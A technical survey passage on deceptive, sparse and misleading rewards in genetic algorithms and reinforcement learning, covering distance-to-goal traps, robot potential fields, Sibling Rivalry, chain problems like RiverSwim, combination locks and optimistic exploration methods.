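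Measuring those averages can take too many samples to be practical. Suppose that one 20-bit string scores 1 and all others score 0. Every fragment of the best string has a higher average than any alternative at the same positions, so the problem is not deceptive. But a correct bit raises the average score by only about two in a million, and in practice no search does better than guessing. A sparse reward like this is flat almost everywhere, which makes the problem hard without misleading the search.

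Forrest and Mitchell based their argument on functions that Reiko Tanese had designed to vary in difficulty. Each function takes a string of bits and adds up 32 terms, and each term in their experiments depends on eight of the bits. A term adds or subtracts its weight depending on whether the number of ones among those eight bits is odd or even, and the signs are chosen so that every weight is added for one particular string. Forrest and Mitchell ran each method on 20 random functions.

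| Method | Bits | Runs that found the best string | Average best score, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 32 | 0 of 20 | 88.1 |
| Same, without crossover | 32 | 0 of 20 | 88.4 |
| Repeated hill climbing | 32 | 0 of 20 | 95.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 128 | 19 of 20 | 99.97 |
| Same, without crossover | 128 | 17 of 20 | 99.85 |
| Repeated hill climbing | 128 | 20 of 20 | 100 |

The longer strings were easier because the terms overlapped less. Each position belongs to eight terms on average in a 32-bit string, so a change that satisfies one term disrupts others, but to only two in a 128-bit string. Crossover hardly mattered because all fragments of fewer than eight bits have the same average score, so there was nothing useful to combine.

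Whether these functions are free of deception depends on how the definition treats ties. Forrest and Mitchell prove that in every comparison at least one of the winning schemata contains a best string, which rules out full deception. They also construct a small function of the same type in which another, tied winner is misleading. Their argument that failure does not require deception therefore rests less on calling the functions nondeceptive than on the overlap experiment, in which changing the overlap turned complete failure into near-certain success.

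Deception does not guarantee failure either. Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected that the definitions of deception use averages over all strings, whereas a genetic algorithm samples from a population that selection has already changed. Suppose strings that start with 111 score 2, strings that start with 0 score 1, and all others score 0. Over all strings, those that start with 0 average 1 and those that start with 1 average 0.5, so the averages favor the wrong first bit. If each string then leaves offspring in proportion to its score, the strings that score 0 disappear. After one round, strings that start with 1 average 2, compared with 1 for strings that start with 0. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, also describe partially deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms and hard for hill climbers.

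Das and Whitley's claim is therefore true only of a searcher that can measure averages exactly, and real searchers have to estimate them from samples. Deception is still a sound explanation of why the five-bit trap is hard, but a problem's difficulty alone is not evidence that it is deceptive.

### Grading rewards in reinforcement learning

Recent reinforcement learning research has mostly examined whether a reward expresses what the designer wants. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function preserves human preferences between trajectories (records of what an agent did). *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare a learned reward with a true one, because training agents on its tasks would take too many resources. A high coefficient is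 good evidence against reward hacking but no evidence against deception, since the reward in the seven-cell row ranks every outcome as its designer would and still traps the agent.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) grades a reward by how much it helps a particular learner. Its criterion updates the learner's current policy with the reward, then measures how well the resulting policy performs, using a good target policy as a reference. This can distinguish helpful rewards from harmful ones, but it requires the learning algorithm and the target policy, and the updates may take a lot of compute. The paper also analyses a simplified learner that plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

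Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, define a property called potential sparsity. Their starting point is a greedy policy that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward and breaks ties at random. A shaping potential φ assigns a number to each state (which here includes a summary of the relevant history) and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ into

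r + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

The reward is potentially sparse if shaping it with some φ raises the greedy policy's return under the original reward. If no φ does this, the reward is potentially dense.

In the seven-cell row, the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so the greedy policy moves at random for three of its four steps. A potential that rises by 1 with each cell to the right makes it go straight to the reward of 10. The row's reward is therefore potentially sparse, but so is a reward given only in cell 7, so the definition doesn't distinguish a misleading reward from a flat one. Where the state summary is complete, using the best return achievable from each state as the potential always makes the greedy policy optimal. Some potential therefore helps exactly when the greedy policy wasn't already optimal.

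Malegaonkar and colleagues apply the definition only if every automaton that reproduces the return must also keep the history the task requires. Their most deceptive rewards do not meet that condition. In one task, an agent had to discover an invisible path across a grid and remember it, and every step off the path reset its position. With only a reward of 1 for success, five types of memory network succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path did not change the best policy, because a perfect agent never incurs it, but the success rate of all five fell to zero. The agents stayed on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out.

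A tiny reward for re-entering familiar squares was nearly as harmful. It cut success to 2–7%, even though collecting it forever would have been worth at most 0.16. Exploration bonuses restored performance in the penalty version, even one worth only 0.3 times the penalty per step. In a different task, where agents had no such way to avoid the penalty, a penalty on moving caused no collapse. A grade based only on the reward would have missed that difference.

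### What a designer can compute before training

| Measure | What it requires | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-distance correlation | Sampled scores and the best solution | Only if the best solution is known |
| Ruggedness | Scores along a random walk | Yes |
| Exact Walsh decomposition | The score of every string | Only for short strings |
| Evolvability | Populations from a real run | No |
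| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Trajectories and human preferences or a true reward | Yes, if the trajectories already exist |
| Informativeness for a learner | The learner, a good target policy and trial updates | Only with a target policy, and at some training cost |
| Potential sparsity | A model of the task and its best return | Only if the task is simple enough to solve exactly |

The myopic exploration gap in Dann and colleagues' theorem takes the agent's exploration rule into account, but calculating it requires knowledge of better policies. For a new task, a designer without such knowledge can measure only ruggedness and alignment, and neither detects deception. A designer who has even one good solution, perhaps from a human demonstration or a smaller version of the task, can do better by checking whether the score rises along the way to it.

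## Distance-to-goal rewards and dead ends

Closeness to the goal is the most obvious dense reward for a task that ends in a particular place, but the score often fails to rise along the way to a good solution. To set it up, a designer only needs to know where the goal is. In state s, with goal g, the agent receives

r(s) = −d(s, g),

where d is usually the straight-line distance. The maximum is in the right place. But the straight line ignores walls, the limits of the agent's joints or wheels, and objects it has to get behind, and any of these can force the agent to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

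A non-goal state s is a trap of depth k if d(s′, g) > d(s, g) for every other state s′ that the agent can reach from s in k steps or fewer. If a learner at s only tries deviations of up to k steps, every deviation lowers its reward.

### A dead end on a grid

Suppose the agent stands on a grid at (0, 0) and the goal is at (2, 0). A U-shaped wall surrounds the agent on three sides. It runs along x = 1 from y = −2 to y = 2, with arms at the top and bottom that reach back to x = −2. At each step the agent tries to move one cell left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if the wall blocks it. The shortest route to the goal goes 3 steps left, 3 up, 5 right and 3 down.

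| Steps taken | Cell | Straight-line distance | Steps still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 14 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | 5.0 | 11 |
| 6 | (−3, 3) | 5.8 | 8 |
| 11 | (2, 3) | 3.0 | 3 |
| 12 | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 13 | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 14 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The dead end is a trap of depth 11. If the reward depends only on where an episode ends, the agent must take 13 correct steps before its reward improves, compared with four in the seven-cell row.

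The timing of the reward also matters. If the agent receives −d at every step, without discounting, it gets −2 per step for staying in the dead end and about −48 in total for the best detour. In an episode of 23 steps or fewer, staying gives a higher return than going to the goal, although 14 steps are enough to get there. Such a reward is wrong, because reaching the goal no longer gives the highest return. Trott and colleagues avoid this in most of their experiments by rewarding only the final position, and they give a reward of 1 within a small radius of the goal.

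A distance-to-goal reward can trap a learner even in open space if its controls are limited. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) describes a vehicle that can turn and drive forwards or backwards but cannot slide sideways. To shift to one side, it turns, drives forwards, turns back and reverses. In the paper's simplified model, if each move covers half a unit, the vehicle ends up a quarter of a unit to the side. Suppose that this position, with the original heading, is the goal. If the heading counts as a coordinate, the distance to the goal starts at 0.25, rises to 0.56 and then 0.71, falls to 0.50, and reaches 0 on the last move. After each of the first three moves, the vehicle is further from the goal than when it started.

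Contact with objects has the same effect. If a robot hand is touching the near side of a box but needs to push from the far side, it first has to back away from the box.

### Potential fields in robot navigation

Roboticists met these traps in the 1980s, when they steered robots with imaginary forces. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, let the goal attract a robot arm and every obstacle repel it at close range. The forces come from an artificial potential, and the robot moves downhill on it:

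U = ½k·d² + ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

Here d is the distance to the goal, ρ is the distance to the obstacle, and k and η set the strength of the two forces. The second term applies only when ρ is below the limit ρ₀. With its sign reversed, this potential is a distance reward with a penalty for coming near obstacles.

Khatib acknowledged that in a cluttered environment the potential can have local minima, where the robot stops before reaching its goal. He blamed the method's local view of the surroundings and proposed that a higher-level planner supply intermediate goals. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, called such traps perhaps the best-known problem with the approach and gave the example of the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. When their robot detected a trap, a global planner took over and computed a new path. They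 also found that the repulsive forces could keep the robot out of an open passage, because the forces from the two sides of a doorway add up to one that points straight away from the opening. They eventually abandoned potential fields, partly because their robot tended to oscillate near walls.

Whether an obstacle traps a robot depends on the obstacle's shape. Suppose a robot moves to reduce its straight-line distance to the goal, and an obstacle stops it at distance D from the goal. Sliding sideways by a small amount t adds about t²/2D to the distance. But if the obstacle's surface curves toward the goal with radius R, sliding also brings the robot closer by about t²/2R. Sliding therefore reduces the distance only if R is smaller than D.

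A round obstacle always meets this condition, because the goal lies beyond its far side. A flat wall never does, nor does the inside of a U, which curves the wrong way. An elliptical wall ten metres long and one metre thick has a radius of curvature of 50 metres at the middle of its long side, so a robot there would be stuck unless the goal was more than 50 metres away. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, derive similar conditions for potentials that also repel the robot from obstacles. With these potentials, the robot can get stuck when an obstacle is too flat and the goal is close to its edge.

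Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, constructed a potential with no false minima for a point-sized robot among round obstacles. They define a navigation function as a smooth potential with exactly one minimum, at the goal, and with its highest value, 1, on every boundary. (They also rule out degenerate flat spots.) Their formula simplifies to

φ = D² / (D^(2k) + β)^(1/k),

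where D is again the distance to the goal. β is a product with one factor for each boundary, and each factor is zero at that boundary. For an obstacle of radius ρ, the factor is the squared distance from its centre minus ρ². At the goal φ is 0. At the edge of an obstacle β is 0, so φ is 1.

The number k sets the strength of the attraction. Increasing it moves every remaining stationary point closer to the edge of an obstacle, where the robot can lower φ by sliding along the edge, so these points become saddles instead of minima. Rimon and Koditschek prove that for any set of round obstacles that do not touch, every k above some threshold gives a navigation function. A robot that follows it downhill reaches the goal from almost every start. The exceptions are starts whose downhill path leads exactly to a saddle, and no smooth potential can eliminate all such starts.

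The formula requires perfect information, because it uses the centre and radius of every obstacle. It also needs a large enough k, and *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) calls this tuning the major drawback of navigation functions. Rimon and Koditschek's later *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) handles more complicated shapes by transforming them into round ones, but still requires complete information about the free space. Kim and Khosla's *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* (1992) uses functions whose value at each point is the average of the values around it, so no point in open space can be a minimum. This method also requires a known environment.

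### Sibling Rivalry

A learning agent usually has no map, so it cannot compute a navigation function. Trott and colleagues' method instead uses the agent's own behaviour to estimate where the trap is. On the curved track mentioned earlier, where each episode lasts five steps, they named the point where the agent got stuck an anti-goal, ḡ, and changed the reward for its final position to 1 within a small radius of the goal and elsewhere to

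r′ = min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)].

With this reward, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

If the dead end in the U-shaped wall is the anti-goal, the reward there is −2. As the agent backs straight out, its distances from the goal and the anti-goal rise together, so the reward stays at −2 instead of falling to −5. Outside the U, the reward climbs to 0 by the tenth step and stays there until the agent reaches the goal, where it is 1. But the inner corners at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are each 2.24 from the goal and 1 from the anti-goal, so the reward there is −1.24, higher than in any neighbouring cell. The anti-goal has replaced one trap with two shallower ones, and the agent needs seven correct steps to reach a higher reward from either one. Trott and colleagues warn that a fixed anti-goal may create new local optima in this way.

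Their algorithm, Sibling Rivalry, therefore keeps updating the anti-goal:

1. Choose a start and a goal, and run the current policy twice from that start.
2. Score each run with r′, using the final state of the other run as its anti-goal.
3. Add the run that ended further from the goal to the training data.
4. Add the closer run only if it reached the goal or if the two runs ended within a distance ε of each other.
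5. After collecting enough pairs, update the policy with a method that learns from its own fresh episodes, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

Training normally makes a policy more like the better of its two runs, so that run's endpoint is an estimate of the optimum the policy is approaching. Sibling Rivalry rewards the other run for ending elsewhere and often leaves the better run out of the policy update. If the agent in the U settles in a corner, that corner becomes the anti-goal. Once both runs reach the goal reliably, the goal and anti-goal nearly coincide, their distance terms cancel, and r′ becomes a sparse reward for success.

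Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in two mazes. The point maze measures 10 by 10 units, and the agent observes its coordinates but not the walls. The ant maze is a U-shaped corridor for a simulated four-legged robot, with one policy choosing subgoals and another moving the legs to reach them. The researchers compared Sibling Rivalry with the plain distance reward and with two ways of learning from a sparse reward. One adds a curiosity bonus for outcomes the agent failed to predict. The other, hindsight relabelling, treats a failed episode as a successful attempt to reach wherever the episode ended. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017).

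| Method | Point maze: runs that found the goal | Ant maze: runs that found the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with plain distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| PPO with curiosity bonus | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the point maze, PPO with the plain distance reward consistently ended up in a corridor at the top. In the ant maze, hindsight relabelling never performed well, even in the runs that found the goal. Each method had only five runs, but the contrast between Sibling Rivalry and the plain distance reward is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two were equally good, all five successes would come from Sibling Rivalry in only one case out of 252.

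The method depends on choosing ε well. In the point maze, low values made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while high values sent it back to the top corridor. In simpler U-shaped mazes, the range of values that worked narrowed as the arms of the U grew longer.

Sibling Rivalry also needs complete episodes between updates, because each episode's final state sets the reward for the other episode in the pair. The experimenter must be able to choose the goal and repeat the start, which is easy in simulation but often laborious with a physical robot. The start may not need to be repeated exactly. When Trott and colleagues drew the two starts independently from the same region, the point-maze agent learned faster, and results on a second task were about the same.

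In that second task, distance can trap an agent even though no detour is necessary. The agent moves over a blank grid of 13 by 13 pixels and has to reproduce a target picture. Its distance from the goal is the number of wrong pixels, and it can always reach the goal without increasing this number. But if 20 of the 169 pixels should be on, an agent that switches one on at random makes the picture worse 149 times out of 169. Agents trained with PPO on plain distance soon learned to avoid switching pixels and made no progress. In a Minecraft building task, an agent rewarded the same way stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks, and those trained with hindsight relabelling also learned the picture task quickly.

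### Why distance rewards failed for a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues had seen similar behaviour two years earlier. They trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which combines a policy with a learned estimate of its return. DDPG failed all three tasks when it was penalised for every step on which the object was not at the target. When they added hindsight relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly.

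They then replaced this sparse reward with

r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p,

where s and s′ are the object's positions before and after a move. With λ = 0 the arm pays for the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it earns a reward for progress. The exponent p determines whether the distance counts as it is or squared. None of these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object did not help either.

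Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the reward differs greatly from the condition for success, which in the pushing task meant ending within 7 cm of the target. The least bad of their rewards penalized squared distance. Moving a box from 30 cm away to 10 cm away removes 89% of that penalty, but the attempt still fails.

The second reason is that the reward penalises clumsy attempts. If a push moves the box a distance L in a random direction, the squared distance to the target rises by L² on average, however far away the target is. An arm that cannot yet control the box therefore does best to leave it alone. In some of Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box. As in the picture task, even the right kind of action lowers the reward until the agent can perform it precisely.

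The experiments show that simple distance rewards can fail badly, but don't rule out better ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful work on difficult manipulation tasks without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated rewards. A reward based on squared distance to the target also solves their toy problem of flipping bits to match a target string, where every correct flip reduces the distance. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, found the result interesting but asked for a companion test on a task where distance rewards were known to work on their own.

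### Learned path distances

A distance that counts the steps along the shortest feasible path has no dead ends. In the last column of the grid table, the next step on the shortest route always lowers the number by one. Computing this distance requires knowing the shortest routes, so recent methods estimate them from recorded movements. The resulting distance is a quasimetric, which means that going through an intermediate state is never shorter than the direct distance (the triangle inequality), but the distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back.

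Yamada and colleagues describe how quasimetric reinforcement learning, a method from 2023, trains such a distance. It pushes states as far apart as possible while keeping the length of every recorded move at 1 or less. In the U-shaped example, a chain of 14 recorded moves around the wall limits the distance from the dead end to the goal to at most 14. No recorded move goes through the wall, so no tighter limit applies and the estimate settles at 14. This works if actions have predictable results and the records cover the route. Without any recorded move around the end of the wall, the data would set no limit on the distance.

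*Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a condition on how fast the estimated distance may change between points. Yamada and colleagues object that this condition assumes equal speed in all directions and does not explicitly include walls. Their method, ReQRL, estimates which movements the controls can produce over a short period, including the vehicle's sideways shift. A separate condition discourages distance estimates that decrease toward a wall. On OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks learned from recorded data, ReQRL mostly had higher success rates than both earlier methods. It addresses traps caused by walls and limited controls, as far as the recorded data reveal them.

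The learned distance may still be wrong. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that a variant trained on several steps at a time typically makes stronger assumptions about the task's structure and can perform worse when they do not hold. The learned distance may also reflect how long past behaviour took instead of how long the best route takes. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which states tend to follow which. If the recorded agents took an average of 40 steps to get from the dead end to the goal, the estimate reflects those 40 steps even though the best route takes 14. According to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), methods with this flaw still often outperform methods based on Q-learning, whose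 errors build up from one estimate to the next.

Contrastive learning can also train an agent without a distance reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that pursues the same hard goal in every episode, without easier subgoals. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) combines contrastive learning with PPO and compares the result with PPO trained on dense rewards. Contrastive learning measures distance between learned representations rather than positions in a room, so two points on either side of a wall no longer seem falsely close. However, the agent still has to get around the wall before it can learn from that experience.

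An agent can get stuck in a maze even when its reward isn't deceptive. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) trained agents on recorded data without rewards, then inferred a reward for each new task from a few labelled examples. The inferred reward was often so diffuse that the goal barely stood out from its surroundings, and policies got stuck. Concentrating the information in fewer dimensions made the reward slope more steeply and raised success on ant-maze tasks by 13 to 18 percentage points, so the original problem was closer to a flat reward than to a deceptive one.

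### Near misses in manipulation

In precise manipulation, the dead end may be only a millimetre from the goal. A peg resting beside its hole is close to its final position, but the robot has to lift it before it can go in. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model to judge progress from several camera views. In a difficult attempt on a real robot, the model's score dropped sharply for misaligned or incorrect insertions and became high only near successful completion, so a misaligned part did not score well just for being close to its goal.

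Tan and colleagues also warn of a "semantic trap", in which a robot collects rewards for intermediate progress instead of finishing the task. If it received its progress score at every step, staying at 90% for ten steps would earn 9, while finishing at once and ending the episode would earn 1. That reward is wrong, not just deceptive, because stalling earns more than finishing. They fix this with a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. After adapting the reward model to a new task with a single demonstration, they raised a robot's success rate from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or one hour of practice.

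*DenseReward* (2026) trains a reward model on artificially generated failures. In a test with a can, a cup and a lemon, the model guided a robot by scoring 28 possible actions at each step. On average, the gripper got closer to the objects than it did with two earlier reward models. But the test measured only the gripper's smallest distance from the object, and a robot can score well on that without picking anything up.

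## Small nearby rewards that keep an agent from a distant large one

An agent can get stuck far from the best reward because it has found a small one nearby that it can collect repeatedly. Researchers study this using problems with only a few states, where they can calculate how long a learner will take to find the larger reward.

### Chains

A chain is a row of states with a small reward at the left end and a larger one at the right end. At each step, the agent tries to move left or right. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) uses a chain of 20 states in which a move left always succeeds and a move right succeeds once in 25 attempts. Moving left at the left end earns 0.8, and moving right at the right end earns 0.9. In a second version, any move left returns the agent to the left end.

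The larger reward is not always worth the journey. Crossing this chain takes an average of 475 attempted moves, during which the agent could have earned 380 at the left end. The right end gives only 0.1 more per step, so the agent needs another 3,800 steps there to break even. In a run of fewer than about 4,300 steps, staying on the left is the best policy and the reward is not deceptive. Discounting also limits how far the agent should travel. If all moves succeed and γ = 0.99, it should travel up to 229 steps to raise its reward from 0.1 to 1 per step, but only up to 11 steps to raise it from 0.8 to 0.9.

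Even when going to the distant reward is worthwhile, the agent first has to discover that. The next table shows the average number of steps an agent takes to reach the right end of a simpler chain, where every move succeeds and the right end is 20 moves away.

| Effect of a move to the left | Agent that moves at random | Agent that prefers left, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One state back | 420 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
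| Back to the left end | 2.1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

A random agent drifting back and forth soon visits all 20 states of the chain, unless every move to the left sends it back to the start. Once the agent has learned to go left for the small reward, it has practically no chance of reaching the distant large one in either version. The small reward therefore makes the easier chain nearly as hard as the one with resets.

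### RiverSwim

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a chain of six states called RiverSwim, in which the agent swims with or against a current. It starts near the left end, where swimming left earns 5. Reaching the right end earns 10,000. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, give the probabilities for each action:

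| Action | Moves left | Stays | Moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim left | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Swim right | 10% | 60% | 30% |

With these numbers, an agent that always swims right gets from the left end to the right end in about 23 steps. An agent that picks its direction at random needs about 2,260 steps because the current carries it back. An agent that has learned to prefer the left and explores with ε = 0.1 needs 1.1 billion steps. Strehl and Littman's test runs lasted 5,000 steps, so a random agent would usually find the large reward, but an agent that had first learned from the small reward would not.

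*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses rewards of 0.1 and 1 and reports that agents often end up always moving left. RiverSwim is still used as a test problem, for instance in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026).

### Combination locks

A combination lock has H stages. At each stage, one of A actions leads to the next stage and all others end the episode. The agent receives its only reward after the last stage. If it chooses actions uniformly and independently, it gets all H right with probability (1/A)^H and needs A^H episodes on average to reach the reward. With four actions and 13 stages, that is about 67 million episodes.

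Some versions also give small rewards for wrong turns. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes one, DeepSea, in which the agent starts at the top of a pyramid and dives one row at each step, either left or right. Diving left earns a small reward, but doing so even once puts the large reward, in the bottom right corner, out of reach.

An agent that has learned to take such wrong turns chooses each correct action with probability ε/A, so it needs (A/ε)^H episodes on average to reach the large reward. For the lock with four actions and 13 stages, that is 6.7 × 10²⁰ episodes at ε = 0.1, ten trillion times as many as an agent that acts at random needs.

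### The myopic exploration gap

Rewards along the way to the goal can shorten the search enormously, but only if they lead in the right direction. In the three grid worlds of Dann and colleagues, the goal is 13 steps from the start, and the small rewards, or breadcrumbs, are either absent, on the shortest path or on a trail to a far corner. The quantity in their theorem, the myopic exploration gap, puts a number on the difference. "Myopic" is their word for dithering exploration. The gap is the largest possible value of

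α = (V′ − V)/√c,

where V is the expected return of the policy the agent currently prefers and V′ is that of any other policy. The number c measures how rarely the agent's exploration samples what it needs in order to compare the two. In a problem with few states, c must be at least 1, and large enough that neither policy takes any action in any state, at any step, more than c times as often as the exploring agent does.

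The square root has a statistical explanation. To detect a difference of V′ − V in noisy returns, an agent needs about 1/(V′ − V)² informative episodes. If only one episode in c is informative, the agent needs about c/(V′ − V)² episodes in total, which is 1/α².

Dann and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent uses policies whose gap is at least α for at most about H²d/α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode and d measures the complexity of the problem. They also construct problems with S states on which epsilon-greedy needs at least order S/α² episodes, so no better general dependence on α is possible.

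In the grid worlds, the agent has four actions, so at ε = 0.1 it takes each non-preferred action with probability 1/40. A breadcrumb is worth 1/26. With breadcrumbs every two steps, an agent that misses one can reach it by changing at most two actions, so c = 40² = 1,600 and the gap is at least (1/26)/40, or 9.6 × 10⁻⁴. If the agent has to change all 13 actions to reach the goal, c is 40¹³, and Dann and colleagues' formula gives a gap of ½ · (1/40)^6.5, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹.

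| Rewards | Gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ for many policies | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Helpful breadcrumbs | At least 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | At most 1.1 million |
| Distracting breadcrumbs, some still to collect | At least 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | At most 1.1 million |
| Distracting breadcrumbs, all collected | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

Distracting breadcrumbs guarantee an agent early progress just as helpful ones do. Its learning stalls only after it has collected the last breadcrumb, so someone watching its score rise could not tell that it was going the wrong way.

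The bound is pessimistic for these worlds because it also covers noisy rewards. Without noise, one visit is enough to learn what a breadcrumb is worth, and the agent reaches the next one after about 1,600 episodes. But the agent would still need 6.7 × 10²⁰ episodes to find the goal after following the distracting trail.

The gap also depends on how much the agent's actions affect the next state. Suppose switching actions never changes the probability of any next state by more than a factor of 1 + 1/13. Dann and colleagues' bound then limits c to about 105 in a 13-step episode, whatever the rewards, because every policy visits much the same states. The bound does not help in a grid world, where each action leads to a different cell. A shaping potential does not help either, because the gap depends on rewards only through the returns of whole policies.

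### Optimism and posterior sampling

Dithering fails on the combination lock because the agent makes each exploratory choice separately. Deep exploration means planning several steps ahead to reach something unknown. One way to do it is optimism, where the agent assumes that every untried action leads to the highest possible reward.

In the lock with four actions and 13 stages, an optimistic agent tries actions at the first stage, ruling out each one that ends the episode. Once it finds the correct action, it repeats that action in every episode and starts testing actions at the second stage. It can make at most three mistakes per stage, so it opens the lock by its 40th episode, compared with 67 million episodes for an agent that acts at random. Small rewards for wrong actions make no difference as long as the agent expects more from untried actions.

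When outcomes are random, one try is not enough. Strehl and Littman's simplest algorithm, MBIE-EB, estimates rewards and transition probabilities from experience and adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries n:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + γ · (estimated value of the next state) + β/√n(s, a).

A state's value includes the bonuses reachable from it, so an untried action many steps away raises the value of every action that leads towards it. Strehl and Littman prove that the agent acts almost optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. This is because, at any moment, its plan is either close to the best one or likely to lead to an action it has not tried often enough, and it runs out of such actions after a limited number of tries.

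For RiverSwim, the guarantee's formula gives 4.6 billion steps before constants and logarithms, even if the agent's policy is allowed to fall short by 1, where returns reach 20. But in practice, 5,000 steps were plenty. The next table gives average total rewards from Szita and Lőrincz. They took the figures for every method except their own, OIM, from Strehl and Littman. The first row is the most an agent could earn from the easiest reward alone.

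| Method | RiverSwim, millions | SixArms, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest reward only | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| E³ | 3.02 | 1.62 |
| R-max | 3.01 | 2.82 |
| MBIE | 3.17 | 9.21 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.09 | 9.49 |
| OIM | 3.20 | 10.01 |

In SixArms, the agent chooses among six slot machines. The first always wins and gives access to a reward of 50 per step, while the last wins once in 100 pulls on average and gives access to 6,000. R-max assigns an optimistic value to each action until the action has been tried a fixed number of times, then switches to an estimate based on the observed results. It did best with a limit of six tries, but the last machine has a 94% chance of not winning in six pulls, in which case R-max treats it as worthless. MBIE, MBIE-EB and OIM reduce their optimism gradually, which helps avoid this problem. The small differences on RiverSwim mean little because the researchers tuned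 every method to the problem.

Szita and Lőrincz also report results for a 50-by-50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and 500 in two other corners. Epsilon-greedy found the far corner in none of 20 runs with ε = 0.2 and in four with ε = 0.4. OIM found it in all 20 runs and came within 0.2% of the best policy after about 31,000 steps. A simple bonus for rarely visited squares also led to the far corner in every run, but only ten runs came within 0.2% of the best policy.

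Posterior sampling replaces the optimistic assumption with a random draw. The agent keeps a probability distribution over all environments that fit its experience. Before each episode, it draws one of them and follows the best policy for that environment. In the lock, some draws contain a large reward behind an untried action. Because the agent keeps the same draw for the whole episode, it goes straight to the stage with that action and tries it. If one draw in ten has this effect, the agent needs at most about 400 episodes on average to open the lock. This works only if the agent's initial distribution allows for large rewards it has not seen.

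Related methods add randomness to the value estimates. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) and *Provable and Practical* (2023) each tested such a method on a version of RiverSwim with 12 states and 40-step episodes. Both methods did about as well as an optimistic algorithm.

### The Hallway experiment and exploration with large networks

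Counting visits works only if the agent returns to the same states. A robot's exact joint angles almost never repeat, so nearly every state would count as new. Dann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all known algorithms with worst-case guarantees for general function approximators, such as large networks, were hard to run because they required either solving an intricate optimisation problem or sampling from a distribution with no simple formula.

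The usual substitute for a visit count is a pseudo-count, which also rises when the agent visits a similar state. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with adding a bonus based on such counts to the reward. The agent keeps exploring after it finds the goal because it still earns bonuses elsewhere. The bonuses also shrink as it explores, but its stored experience still contains the old, higher values. An agent may therefore head for the most novel state and spend the whole episode there.

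Whitney and colleagues' method, DEEP, trains one policy on the task reward and another on up-to-date exploration bonuses. To choose an action, it draws several candidates from the task policy and favours those the exploration policy rates highly. The team compared DEEP with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages randomness in its actions but does not seek out new states.

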